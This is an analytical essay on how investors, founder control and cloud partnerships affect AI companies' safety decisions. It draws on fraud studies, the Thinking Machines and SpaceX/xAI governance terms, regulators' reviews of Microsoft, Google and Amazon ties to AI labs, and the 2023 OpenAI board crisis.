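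Ewens and Malenko found that independent directors are especially likely to join a startup's board when founders and investors have more to disagree about. These directors settle disputes at first and act more as advisers later. According to ECGI's *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle*, a summary from a network of corporate-governance researchers, a tie-breaking director is more likely when the venture firm has a reputation for replacing executives.

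Founders therefore seem to take the threat of dismissal seriously enough to want a neutral director on the board. But the study recorded who sat on the board, not which products the directors approved or delayed. A director who can settle a dispute over strategy may also know nothing about testing an AI model.

### Investor control and fraud

Fraud is a better test of whether investors restrain misconduct, since founders who lie about their company often harm the people who funded it. *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (Tian, Udell and Yu, 2015) cites earlier research which found that venture investors visited each company nearly twenty times a year, so they should have had a chance to notice fraud.

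Tian and colleagues studied venture investors who failed to prevent accounting fraud at their companies. The companies went public between 1995 and 2005 and later faced lawsuits over fraud that took place before the listing or within two years after it. Once the fraud came to light, the investors raised less money for new funds, had to use lower-ranked investment banks, and found it harder to list their other companies. More reputable venture firms also became less likely to invest alongside them.

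These penalties give some investors a stronger reason to monitor than others. Tian and colleagues found that the damage was greatest for venture firms that had invested early and led the group of investors, and mostly negligible for those that had sold out long before the fraud. Penalties also appeared to be milder when business conditions encouraged fraud generally. If the same were true of AI accidents, investors could expect the least punishment during a boom in which many companies were neglecting safety.

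*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. It covers 614 cases in which American venture-backed startups faced allegations of fraud, drawn from government actions, private lawsuits and news reports. A revised version covers 654 cases and reaches similar conclusions.

One part of the study compared 4,094 newly listed companies, because all face similar scrutiny once their shares trade publicly. After accounting for industry, year, growth and size, venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a fraud class action within two years, a gap equal to 54 percent of the average rate. Venture investors may pick companies that are unusually tempted to exaggerate, but the result held when the researchers used the local supply of venture money to predict which startups would get it.

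The researchers also compared venture-backed startups with one another. Those with founder-controlled boards were 88 percent more likely to begin a fraud than those where investors held or shared control. The link remained when the researchers compared the same company at different times. Fraud was still rare in both groups, with about 7 startups in 10,000 beginning one in an average year. Since founders controlled about half the boards, that implies an annual rate of roughly 5 in 10,000 where investors held or shared control, and 9 in 10,000 where founders held control.

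The two results are compatible, since venture money may increase the pressure to exaggerate while investors with board power prevent some of the resulting fraud. Other findings in the study suggest the same. Fraud was more common where a company had more investors, perhaps because each expected another to monitor the company. It was also more common where investors had negotiated a liquidation preference greater than their original investment, which fits Broughman and Wansley's argument that such terms encourage gambling.

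Startups that first raised money in a hot market, when investors were paying unusually high prices, were also more likely to commit fraud later. Tian and colleagues found that investors suffered consequences for failing to stop fraud, but founders accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with clean records.

These results warrant caution because the researchers counted allegations, including some that courts dismissed, and often lacked information about boards. The paper has also not yet been peer-reviewed. Founders who insist on controlling the board might also be the ones most inclined to lie, though measures of governance predicted fraud much better than the founders' age, education or experience did.

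The bigger limitation for AI safety is that the general public was a victim in only a minority of the cases. Investors were victims in 89 percent of the cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and the general public in 6.5 percent. In the Justice Department's criminal cases, the public's share was 22 percent. Dyck and colleagues also left out misconduct that didn't involve alleged fraud, such as bribery and breaches of labour law. An AI company that told its investors the truth about a dangerous model and then released it would not have appeared in their data.

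### Uber, Theranos and WeWork

These companies show what investors tolerated and what made them act. But they are famous because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often investors prevent trouble.

According to *Risk Seeking Governance*, the venture investors on Uber's board tolerated several scandals under its founder, Travis Kalanick. The company spied on regulators, harassed journalists and ignored credible complaints of sexual harassment. Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after a group of large investors demanded it. The monitoring model can explain why investors had the power to remove him, but it doesn't easily explain why they waited until the scandals were public. The delay makes more sense if they put up with misconduct while the company was growing quickly and stepped in when the misconduct threatened the value of their shares.

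Theranos claimed to have invented a better way to test blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, controlled a majority of the votes, so investors couldn't have outvoted her even if they had known her claims were false. One investor, Partner Fund Management, sued for fraud in 2016, and the SEC and the Justice Department brought cases in 2018. By then, as Dyck and colleagues recount, the company had misled patients and doctors, causing wrong diagnoses and delayed treatment.

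Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, deceived her investors, so the case doesn't fit the picture of investors coaxing a timid founder into taking risks. Better monitoring would also have protected outsiders, since an investor who had insisted on independent tests of the technology could have saved its own money and spared some patients harm. An AI investor has the same reason to check whether a model works as advertised. But that check may not protect outsiders from a model that is very good at breaking into computers, because the model may work as advertised and the investor could make money from it.

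The board of WeWork, which rented out shared offices, accepted lavish perks, jobs for relatives and deals between the company and its founder, Adam Neumann. Under the monitoring model, investors should stop this sort of behaviour, whereas Broughman and Wansley expect them to allow it in exchange for rapid growth. WeWork's backers tolerated Neumann's conduct for years, until it stood in the way of selling their shares. He gave up the chief executive's job in September 2019, after stock-market investors balked at the company's planned listing.

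## How much control have AI founders kept from their investors?

Founders of a few highly sought-after AI companies have kept so much control that all their investors together couldn't outvote them. At Thinking Machines Lab, the founder reportedly has more votes on the board than all the other directors combined. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the charter drafted for its stock-market listing allows Elon Musk to be removed only by a vote he controls. Most startups still raise money on standard terms that give investors the usual vetoes.

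### What founders now ask for

In *When Everyone Wants In*, lawyers at the firm Goodwin describe how terms in the most competitive AI deals have shifted in founders' favour. None of the terms is new, but founders now ask for several at once and often get them in the first round they raise from professional investors. Goodwin attributes the change to competition among investors. Private investment funds held a record $4.63 trillion of unspent money in mid-2025, and many are trying to invest in the same few companies.

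Some founders get a majority of the board seats, or extra votes for the seats they hold. They can keep these powers after they stop running the company. Under the NVCA's model voting agreement, by contrast, a founder who leaves loses her say in who fills the founders' seat.

Founders also ask for super-voting stock, usually with ten votes a share. The table shows the effect at Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company, whose founders own 23 percent after its Series B round. Everyone else's shares carry one vote each.

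| Votes per founder share | Tarnbeck founders' share of the votes | Ownership that founders need for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | More than 50% |
| 10 | 75% | More than 9.1% |
| 100 | 97% | More than 1% |

Founders' extra votes count only when all shareholders vote together. They don't override a veto that preferred shareholders hold as a separate class, so founders also bargain to narrow those vetoes. Goodwin gives the example of a veto over a sale that applies only if the investors would receive less than an agreed multiple of their money. Suppose Tarnbeck's investors put in $50 million and the multiple is three. They could block a sale that would pay them $140 million but not one that would pay them $160 million. A buyer who planned to scrap Tarnbeck's safety team could avoid the veto by raising its offer.

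Some founders have vetoes attached to their common stock. According to Goodwin, these can cover mergers, new financing, major changes of direction, and the hiring and firing of executives. Founders use these vetoes as shareholders, so a director's fiduciary duty is less of a concern. A veto over firing executives could stop investors from replacing the chief executive, which is the investors' strongest indirect way to influence a release.

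Financial terms also affect control. Some companies negotiate two rounds in one deal, with a higher price already set for the second. If the investors are bound to pay both instalments, they can't threaten to withhold the second to influence the founders. Other founders get agreed dates on which they may sell some of their shares. Broughman and Wansley expect investors to offer favours like this in return for risk-taking, so investors who give up their votes may still get the bold strategy they want.

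Goodwin stresses that this is happening only in "a narrow slice of the market" and writes that published data still show standard terms, including investors' vetoes, as the norm elsewhere. Goodwin doesn't count how many AI deals contain the new terms, so its account is better evidence of what the strongest founders can get than of what a typical AI founder has. It also warns that terms from famous deals tend to spread, because other founders' lawyers cite them as precedents.

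Control of boards began shifting towards founders before the AI boom, as Ewens and Malenko's figures showed. But a founder who shares control of a board can still lose a vote.

### Mira Murati's vote at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025 she was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Documents shown to potential investors gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas in The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*.

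Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined, so she always has a majority. If there are four other directors with one vote each, she has five votes out of nine. If investors then add two directors, she has seven out of thirteen.

An ordinary founder majority on the board is easier to lose, because investors tend to gain seats with each round. Greg Sands, founder of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures, says in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) that Murati's formula solves this problem for founders. He had seen it only once before in 25 years of investing, in another deal around the same time. The founding team would also get shares with 100 times the normal votes, so investors would have little chance of winning a shareholder vote either.

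Investors had reasons to agree. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures pointed out that if the company failed, a firm like Microsoft might still pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team, and the liquidation preference could return the investors' money. If it succeeded, they would own part of the next Google or Meta. An investor who thinks this way is betting on Murati and has little need to overrule her.

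Some funds turned the deal down because Murati's pitch contained no information about products or financial plans, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected to the vote. He told Garfinkle that it defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. He expected few investors to accept such a term.

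Thinking Machines completed its $2 billion round in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. Six months later, Murati told staff that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Two other researchers resigned during the same meeting, and OpenAI hired all three. The Information reported that the events "rattled" some of the investors, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

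Directors can ordinarily replace a chief executive they have lost confidence in, but under the reported terms, Murati's board would need her own vote to replace her. Investors could still refuse to pay the price she wanted, and talks at a valuation of $50 billion or more ended without a deal.

The arrangement seems to have survived. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* still described Murati as controlling the board's votes on major corporate decisions. By November the venture firm Accel was close to leading a $5 billion round at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, according to a Business Insider report summarised in iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Garfinkle had expected later investors to demand more traditional terms if the company's performance was mediocre. Accel and Thinking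 Machines declined to discuss the deal, so it isn't clear whether the new investors asked Murati to give anything up.

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, as Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* notes, but that form gives the other directors no extra votes. In July 2026 the company published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. If the board voted on the release, Murati's vote alone would have decided it.

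Murati herself, reflecting on her time at OpenAI, said in June 2026 that the structure of governance "should not hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). She described her lab's sharing of knowledge and tools as a way to involve more people. Outsiders can study a published model and may find its flaws, but they have no say in whether the company releases the next one.

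### Elon Musk at xAI and SpaceX

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. xAI gave up the status after about a year, in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

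xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as mergers of companies "under common control". In other words, Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time, even though xAI had outside investors. Since the second merger, SpaceX's board has had the final say over xAI's models.

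The amendment, filed in June 2026 ahead of the planned listing, sets out who would control that board. The public would buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each and elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, or six on a ten-person board. As long as he also holds a majority of the combined votes, he can choose the other four. Class B shareholders must separately approve certain mergers and sales.

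Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before SpaceX's offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He would keep a large majority afterwards, but sources disagree on its size. Fortune (2026) put it at 82.4 percent, while the Council of Institutional Investors, an investor group, put it at 88.4 percent in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Fortune's figure looks more likely, because selling new one-vote shares to the public would normally reduce Musk's percentage.

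Only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fund overseers who objected to the listing pointed out that he would therefore have to vote against himself to be removed, Fortune reported. This protects him more than most super-voting structures would. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that a founder with extra votes can usually replace directors who turn against him, but until he does, the board can formally dismiss him as chief executive.

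Several venture investors, including Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek, sit on SpaceX's board, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. They can question Musk about an AI model and vote against releasing it. But under the planned charter, they couldn't dismiss him for ignoring them, and he could replace them.

Public shareholders would find it hard even to propose a vote on, for example, publishing safety tests for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Under the planned bylaws, a shareholder would need to own $1 million of voting shares, or 3 percent of them, for at least six months. The shareholder would also have to seek support from the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. If Musk has more than 80 percent of the votes, nobody could meet that requirement without asking him, and he could then vote the proposal down.

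The Council of Institutional Investors accepts that founder-led companies can create great value, but wants each share to have one vote. If a company does give some shares extra votes, the council wants those votes to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. SpaceX's Class B shares have no time limit. They lose their extra votes when Musk sells them, but generally not when he passes them to relatives or family trusts.

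### Does founder control make an AI company safer?

Suppose Tarnbeck's chief executive had Murati's board vote when the safety team asked for a three-month delay. Whether she chose to wait or to launch on time, the other four directors (her co-founder, the two investors and the independent director) couldn't overrule or dismiss her, even if they all voted together. She could also repeal any earlier rule that required the board to approve dangerous models.

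The case for founder control is strongest if investors are as keen on risk as Broughman and Wansley think, because a more cautious founder can then use her votes to resist them. But her votes give her only limited protection, because they can't force a fund to invest.

Founder control also protects founders who are careless about safety from being dismissed. Uber's investors eventually forced Travis Kalanick out, but under SpaceX's planned charter, shareholders couldn't do the same to Musk, even after something like the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok.

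Dyck and colleagues found a link between founder-controlled boards and alleged fraud, which also counts against founder control. But no comparable study covers the release of dangerous AI models.

Founder control therefore makes safety depend heavily on one person's judgement, which can change while her voting power stays the same. A founder who was cautious when investors first backed her may become less cautious once a rival takes her customers. She may also step down but keep control of the board, as Goodwin describes, or leave her shares to heirs whose views on safety nobody considered when the investors agreed to the terms.

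## How can investors without votes influence an AI company?

Investors without votes can influence an AI company by controlling something it needs, such as its next funding round, its computing power or its access to customers. This leverage is strongest when the company can't get what it needs elsewhere. Britain's competition regulator found that Microsoft had a great deal of leverage over OpenAI, but that Google didn't have enough over Anthropic to materially influence its commercial policy. Both findings concern business decisions, and neither shows an investor changing the release of a dangerous model.

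### Refusing the next round

Weiss points out that investors gain leverage as a startup uses up its cash. Suppose Tarnbeck, the fictional AI company, has $60 million in the bank, spends $10 million a month, and would need three months to find a new investor. Its chief executive can ignore an existing investor's demands today, but in four months she will have only two months of cash left, which is too little time to find a replacement. The investor might then refuse to pay unless the company speeds up the release of a product that could be unsafe.

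Tarnbeck can look for another backer, but the refusal makes one harder to find. The existing investor has seen the accounts and met the staff, so outsiders will wonder what it knows. Suppose one startup in five at this stage has a serious hidden problem, and existing investors refuse to fund 80 percent of those startups and 10 percent of the healthy ones. Out of 100 startups, they refuse 16 troubled ones and 8 healthy ones. An outsider who hears of a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance of trouble from one in five to two in three.

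Outsiders can infer less from a refusal if investors often quarrel with healthy startups over strategy. If investors refused 40 percent of healthy startups, the chance that a refused startup was in trouble would be only one in three. Tarnbeck's chief executive can explain that the quarrel is about a safety test, but a founder with a failing product would have reason to say the same thing.

An investor can also agree to pay in instalments, with the second due only if Tarnbeck launches its model by 1 September. If the safety team asks for a delay until October, the investor doesn't have to threaten anyone, because it owes Tarnbeck nothing if the company misses the deadline. The investor could still choose to pay, and might ask for something in return. The same method could support caution if the condition were a completed safety test instead of a launch.

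### Weiss's bargaining model

Weiss uses a simple model to ask whether such pressure would work on someone who cares only about what is best for society. In the model, this person controls an early-stage startup with one product. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 units but make it somewhat less profitable. The startup's only funder is an investor who is indifferent to society's interests. The investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, which is worth 0 to society.

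| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | Controller's choice if free | Controller's choice under pressure | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -15 | -5 | Release nothing (0) | Let the company close (0) | 0 |
| -5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

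In the top row, the product would do more harm than good even with the feature. The controller wouldn't release it anyway, so the pressure makes no difference to society.

In the middle row, the feature turns a harmful product into a useful one, and a controller who was free to wait would build the feature. Under pressure, she can either release the product without it, worth -5, or let the company close. She lets it close, so the investor doesn't get its early launch and society loses a product worth 5.

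In the bottom row, the product is useful even without the feature. The controller would like to release the version worth 15, but a product worth 5 is better than none, so she gives in to the investor. Society loses the 10 units the feature would have added.

The same reasoning works for other values. Pressure causes society no loss if the product is worth less than -10 without the feature. Between -10 and 0, the loss rises from 0 to 10, and above 0 it stays at 10. The controller therefore gives in only when the unsafe version is good for society, which is also when the pressure does the most damage.

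Weiss concludes that a controller who gives in isn't necessarily corrupt or insincere. Only what he calls a fundamentalist, who wants to minimise risk whatever the consequences, could ignore the pressure completely, and that person would also deprive society of useful products. In the bottom row, if a fundamentalist let the company close, society would lose 15 units instead of 10.

But a stubborn controller might never have to close the company. If the investor knew she would refuse, it would gain nothing from making the threat, and society might get the product worth 15. So a reputation for stubbornness could help a reasonable controller.

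The model also assumes that the controller knows what the product is worth to society. In practice, Tarnbeck's chief executive might have one report suggesting that it is worth -5, in which case she should let the company close, and another suggesting 5, in which case she should launch. An investor could influence her just by making the second report more attractive to believe, since believing it would let her keep the company alive with a clear conscience.

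### Would the investor carry out the threat?

An investor that closes a company also loses most of its own stake, so the controller may decide that the investor's threat to close it is a bluff. Weiss's model doesn't include the investor's gains and losses, but they are easy to add.

Suppose Tarnbeck needs another $30 million to survive while it builds a safety feature, and only one investor can provide it. If Tarnbeck launches now, sales will cover its costs and the investor's shares will be worth $40 million. If the investor pays for the delay, its shares will be worth $50 million, or $20 million after subtracting the new $30 million. If the investor refuses and Tarnbeck closes, the investor will get back $5 million from the sale of the company's equipment.

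The investor would prefer an immediate launch. But if the chief executive insists on the feature, the investor does better by paying for the delay than by closing the company. Its earlier investments make no difference, because refusing to pay won't recover them. The investor's threat to close the company becomes credible only if closing it is worth more to the investor than paying.

| Situation | Investor's gain if it pays for the delay | Investor's gain if Tarnbeck closes | Is the threat credible? |
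|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| A rival will launch during the delay, so the shares will be worth only $32 million | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| A larger company will pay for Tarnbeck's staff and technology, which returns $25 million to the investor | $20 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Closing Tarnbeck will make other founders more obedient, which is worth $20 million to the investor | $20 million | $25 million | Yes |

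In the second row, competition makes the threat more credible because the investor has much less reason to keep funding Tarnbeck if a delay lets a rival launch first. In the third row, the liquidation preference helps the investor recover its money.

A sale to a larger company also changes the controller's choice. Weiss treats closure as worth 0 to society, but the buyer might finish the product and release it without the safety feature. If that outcome were worth -8, a controller whose product is worth -5 would give in to the threat and release it, knowing it was harmful, rather than let the company close.

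The investor can also make a smaller threat, which would cost it less to carry out. It might offer Tarnbeck $15 million instead of $30 million, or demand more shares for the same money. The chief executive might then cut the testing programme by half, even without a threat of closure.

A rival funder makes the largest difference. If another fund will provide the $30 million and accept the delay, Tarnbeck can build the feature, and society gets the full 15 units shown in the bottom row of Weiss's table. The first investor can still refuse, and it loses less by refusing than before, because it keeps its old shares while someone else pays to keep the company alive. This makes its threat more credible, but the threat puts much less pressure on Tarnbeck, which can get the money elsewhere.

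Turning to a second fund only works if that fund invests before the cash runs out, isn't put off by the first investor's refusal, and doesn't also want an early launch. If Broughman and Wansley are right that venture funds generally like risk, replacing one with another may not give the company much more time for testing. A company that needs billions of dollars also has fewer other funders to turn to than one that needs $30 million.

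Founders and employees can make threats too. Weiss notes that if an important founder leaves, investors may be left with little more than an empty shell. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A founder who cared about safety could resist an early launch by threatening to leave, if the investors thought she was hard to replace and willing to go.

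### Computing power, customers and information

A strategic investor may supply much more than money. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, described three such relationships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

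The partnerships require the AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a cloud firm invests $1 billion in Tarnbeck, which agrees to spend $700 million of it renting the firm's computers. Most of the money returns to the cloud firm as revenue, and Tarnbeck depends on the firm for both cash and computers.

This arrangement can make a threat more or less credible, depending on whether the cloud firm has spare computers. If it has idle computers, abandoning Tarnbeck would lose it a large customer as well as the value of its shares. If computers are scarce, it can rent the ones Tarnbeck was using to someone else the next day.

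Tarnbeck may find it hard to move to another supplier. Its contract may require it to use only one cloud firm for certain work, and software written for one kind of chip won't necessarily run on another. The FTC's staff point out that customers can only rent the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through each firm's cloud service. If Tarnbeck had designed its training software around one of these chips, its engineers might have to rewrite much of it before the company could switch.

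A cloud firm could therefore put pressure on Tarnbeck just by being slow to provide extra capacity. The effect on safety would depend on what Tarnbeck gave up. It might run fewer safety tests to keep serving customers, or it might postpone training a more dangerous model.

Cloud firms also help AI developers find customers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, and Google sells access through Vertex AI. A cloud firm could refuse to list a model until it passed certain tests, or offer to promote it more in return for an earlier release. The developer can resist this pressure more easily if it also sells directly to customers, as Anthropic does.

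Cloud firms that partner with an AI company may learn more about it than a board observer would. The FTC's staff found that these partnerships give cloud firms access to financial data and information about model performance, and may let each side place engineers at the other. A startup can exclude an observer from a sensitive discussion, but it would be harder to hide a model's ability to break into networks from a cloud firm's engineer who helps run it.

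An investor who learned of such a problem could urge the company to fix it. The FTC's staff, who were studying competition, worried instead that cloud firms would use what they learned to build competing products, and they didn't list safety among their concerns. They cautioned that their report covered only three partnerships and wasn't a formal legal or economic analysis.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

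Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent fifteen months investigating how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the CMA's decision on whether Microsoft had moved from "material influence", the ability to affect OpenAI's commercial policy, to "de facto control", the ability to determine it.

Microsoft's formal rights at OpenAI were modest for such a large investor. Its vetoes were mostly ordinary protections for a financial investor, and it couldn't appoint a director. Its earlier agreements had let it appoint one to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did. It gained the right to send a board observer in December 2023 and gave up that right in July 2024.

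The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence, and Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The regulator saw instances in both companies' internal documents where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial plans considerably.

Microsoft had also been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power for several years. This affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration didn't go ahead, and the software company seems to have built its product with OpenAI's publicly available service instead.

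But Microsoft didn't always get what it wanted, and OpenAI found other suppliers and investors. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply computing power. For most new capacity it kept only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. OpenAI could also get computers from other suppliers for research and training, which allowed it to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion.

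The CMA thought that new money from other funders had made OpenAI less financially dependent on Microsoft, and that the new computing arrangements had reduced its overall reliance on the company. It concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy but not determine it.

There is less evidence about safety decisions. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, and it denied that Microsoft had any material influence over it. Later, in September 2024, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI's earlier claim about safety work therefore deserves some caution, although the CMA saw other evidence that OpenAI developed its models independently.

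The CMA also removed many details from the published decision because the companies considered them confidential. The remaining examples are about customers, partners and computers. They show that an investor without a board seat can affect decisions about a company's direction, but they don't show Microsoft speeding up or delaying a release because of the risks it posed.

Microsoft also had power that didn't depend on persuading OpenAI. Its licence covered most of OpenAI's technology, and both companies could sell products based on it, subject to some restrictions. Suppose Tarnbeck had given a similar licence to a cloud firm that invested in it, and Tarnbeck's board then delayed a launch by three months to fix a security flaw. Unless the licence said otherwise, the cloud firm could launch a product with the same flaw in the meantime, undoing the board's safety decision without having any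 votes.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google had less leverage over Anthropic, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It owned non-voting shares, had no right to appoint a director, and held debt that could convert only into more non-voting shares. A separate agreement, first signed in October 2022, entitled Google to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

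The right to give advice can matter if the adviser also controls something the company needs. The CMA accepted this in principle, but noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights and might want different things. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in commercial decisions. The two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters such as running Anthropic's models on Google's computers.

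Anthropic had also avoided relying on one supplier. Amazon was its main cloud provider, Google supplied some of the rest of its cloud computing, and several investors provided money. Anthropic sold its models directly as well as through both firms' clouds. The contracts didn't require Anthropic to get Google's consent for any course of action. The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

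A company may avoid a plan because it expects an important investor to object. The CMA's guidance allows it to consider this kind of influence, which is hard to detect because the investor never has to say anything. If Tarnbeck's chief executive dropped a three-month delay before mentioning it to her cloud supplier, the two companies' emails might contain no sign of pressure. The CMA looked at Anthropic's internal documents as well as its contact with Google, which makes hidden deference less likely but still possible.

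The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion in debt that could convert into non-voting shares, and had the right to advise Anthropic's managers and raise concerns with them. However much influence this gave Amazon, the deal was too small for the CMA to review under British merger law, because Anthropic's annual turnover in Britain was no more than £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant British market was below 25 percent. The CMA did say that supply contracts and advisory rights like Amazon's could contribute to material influence in some circumstances.

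Both decisions about Anthropic date from 2024. The company has since committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and very few firms can supply it on that scale. Having two large suppliers still helps if one makes an unwelcome demand, but only if the other has enough spare computers to take over the work.

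## Did investors force OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023?

Investors probably couldn't have forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Sam Altman if the employees had accepted his dismissal. No investor had a vote on the board, and reports that investors pressured it came from unnamed sources. The directors agreed to reinstate him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. That threat was credible because Microsoft, the largest investor, had promised them jobs.

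### Who could dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023, the six-member board of a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI's business. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

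The board had six members, so removing Altman without his and Brockman's votes required all four of the others to agree. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Removal became feasible only after several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

Microsoft could veto some of OpenAI's decisions, but apparently not the choice of chief executive. GeekWire reviewed documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, including a June 2019 OpenAI memo that gave investors in the for-profit arm a vote on "Major Decisions", such as mergers, dissolution, changes to the company's structure and payments to partners. Investors' votes depended on how much they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of these decisions alone. GeekWire doesn't mention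 the choice of chief executive among them. Microsoft had also never used its earlier right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board.

### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day, they told Altman he was fired and immediately published a statement. In it they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had heard the news from Murati only 10 or 15 minutes before Altman did. The board also removed Brockman, who resigned from the company within hours, as did its head of research and a handful of other researchers.

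On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Also on Saturday, Fan and Nguyen recount, unnamed sources told the press that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees.

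But on Sunday the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter to the board. They threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Good Morning America later put the number of employees at 800 and reported that nearly all had signed.

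Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would chair a new three-member board with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The employees had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed. They had also asked for Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as new independent directors, and got only Taylor. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal.

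### Four explanations

All these explanations may contain some truth, but they predict different things.

| What made the board give way | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' money | The board gives in once investors threaten to stop funding OpenAI | Unnamed people reported pressure on Saturday, but the board hired Shear on Sunday |
| Microsoft's offer | Employees threaten to leave together after Microsoft offers them jobs | The letter followed the public offer within a day and relied on it |
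| Employees' loyalty or shares | Employees rebel before they have another job to go to | Researchers resigned on Friday, and many others told Altman they would follow |
| The board's failure to explain | People turn against the board because they don't know its reasons | Nadella got no clear answer, but Murati knew many of the accusations and still signed the letter |

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, so it was natural to suspect that Microsoft would threaten to withhold them. On Sunday morning, before Microsoft's public offer of jobs, Kahn (2023) wrote that if Altman returned, he would probably have Nadella to thank (*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*).

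The board's decision to hire Shear suggests that pressure from investors wasn't enough by itself. GeekWire's account of Microsoft's messages during the crisis includes no threat to withhold money or computers. An investor could have made such a threat by phone, but Musk's lawyers chose the court exhibits to support his case against OpenAI and Microsoft, and they had every reason to include any written threat.

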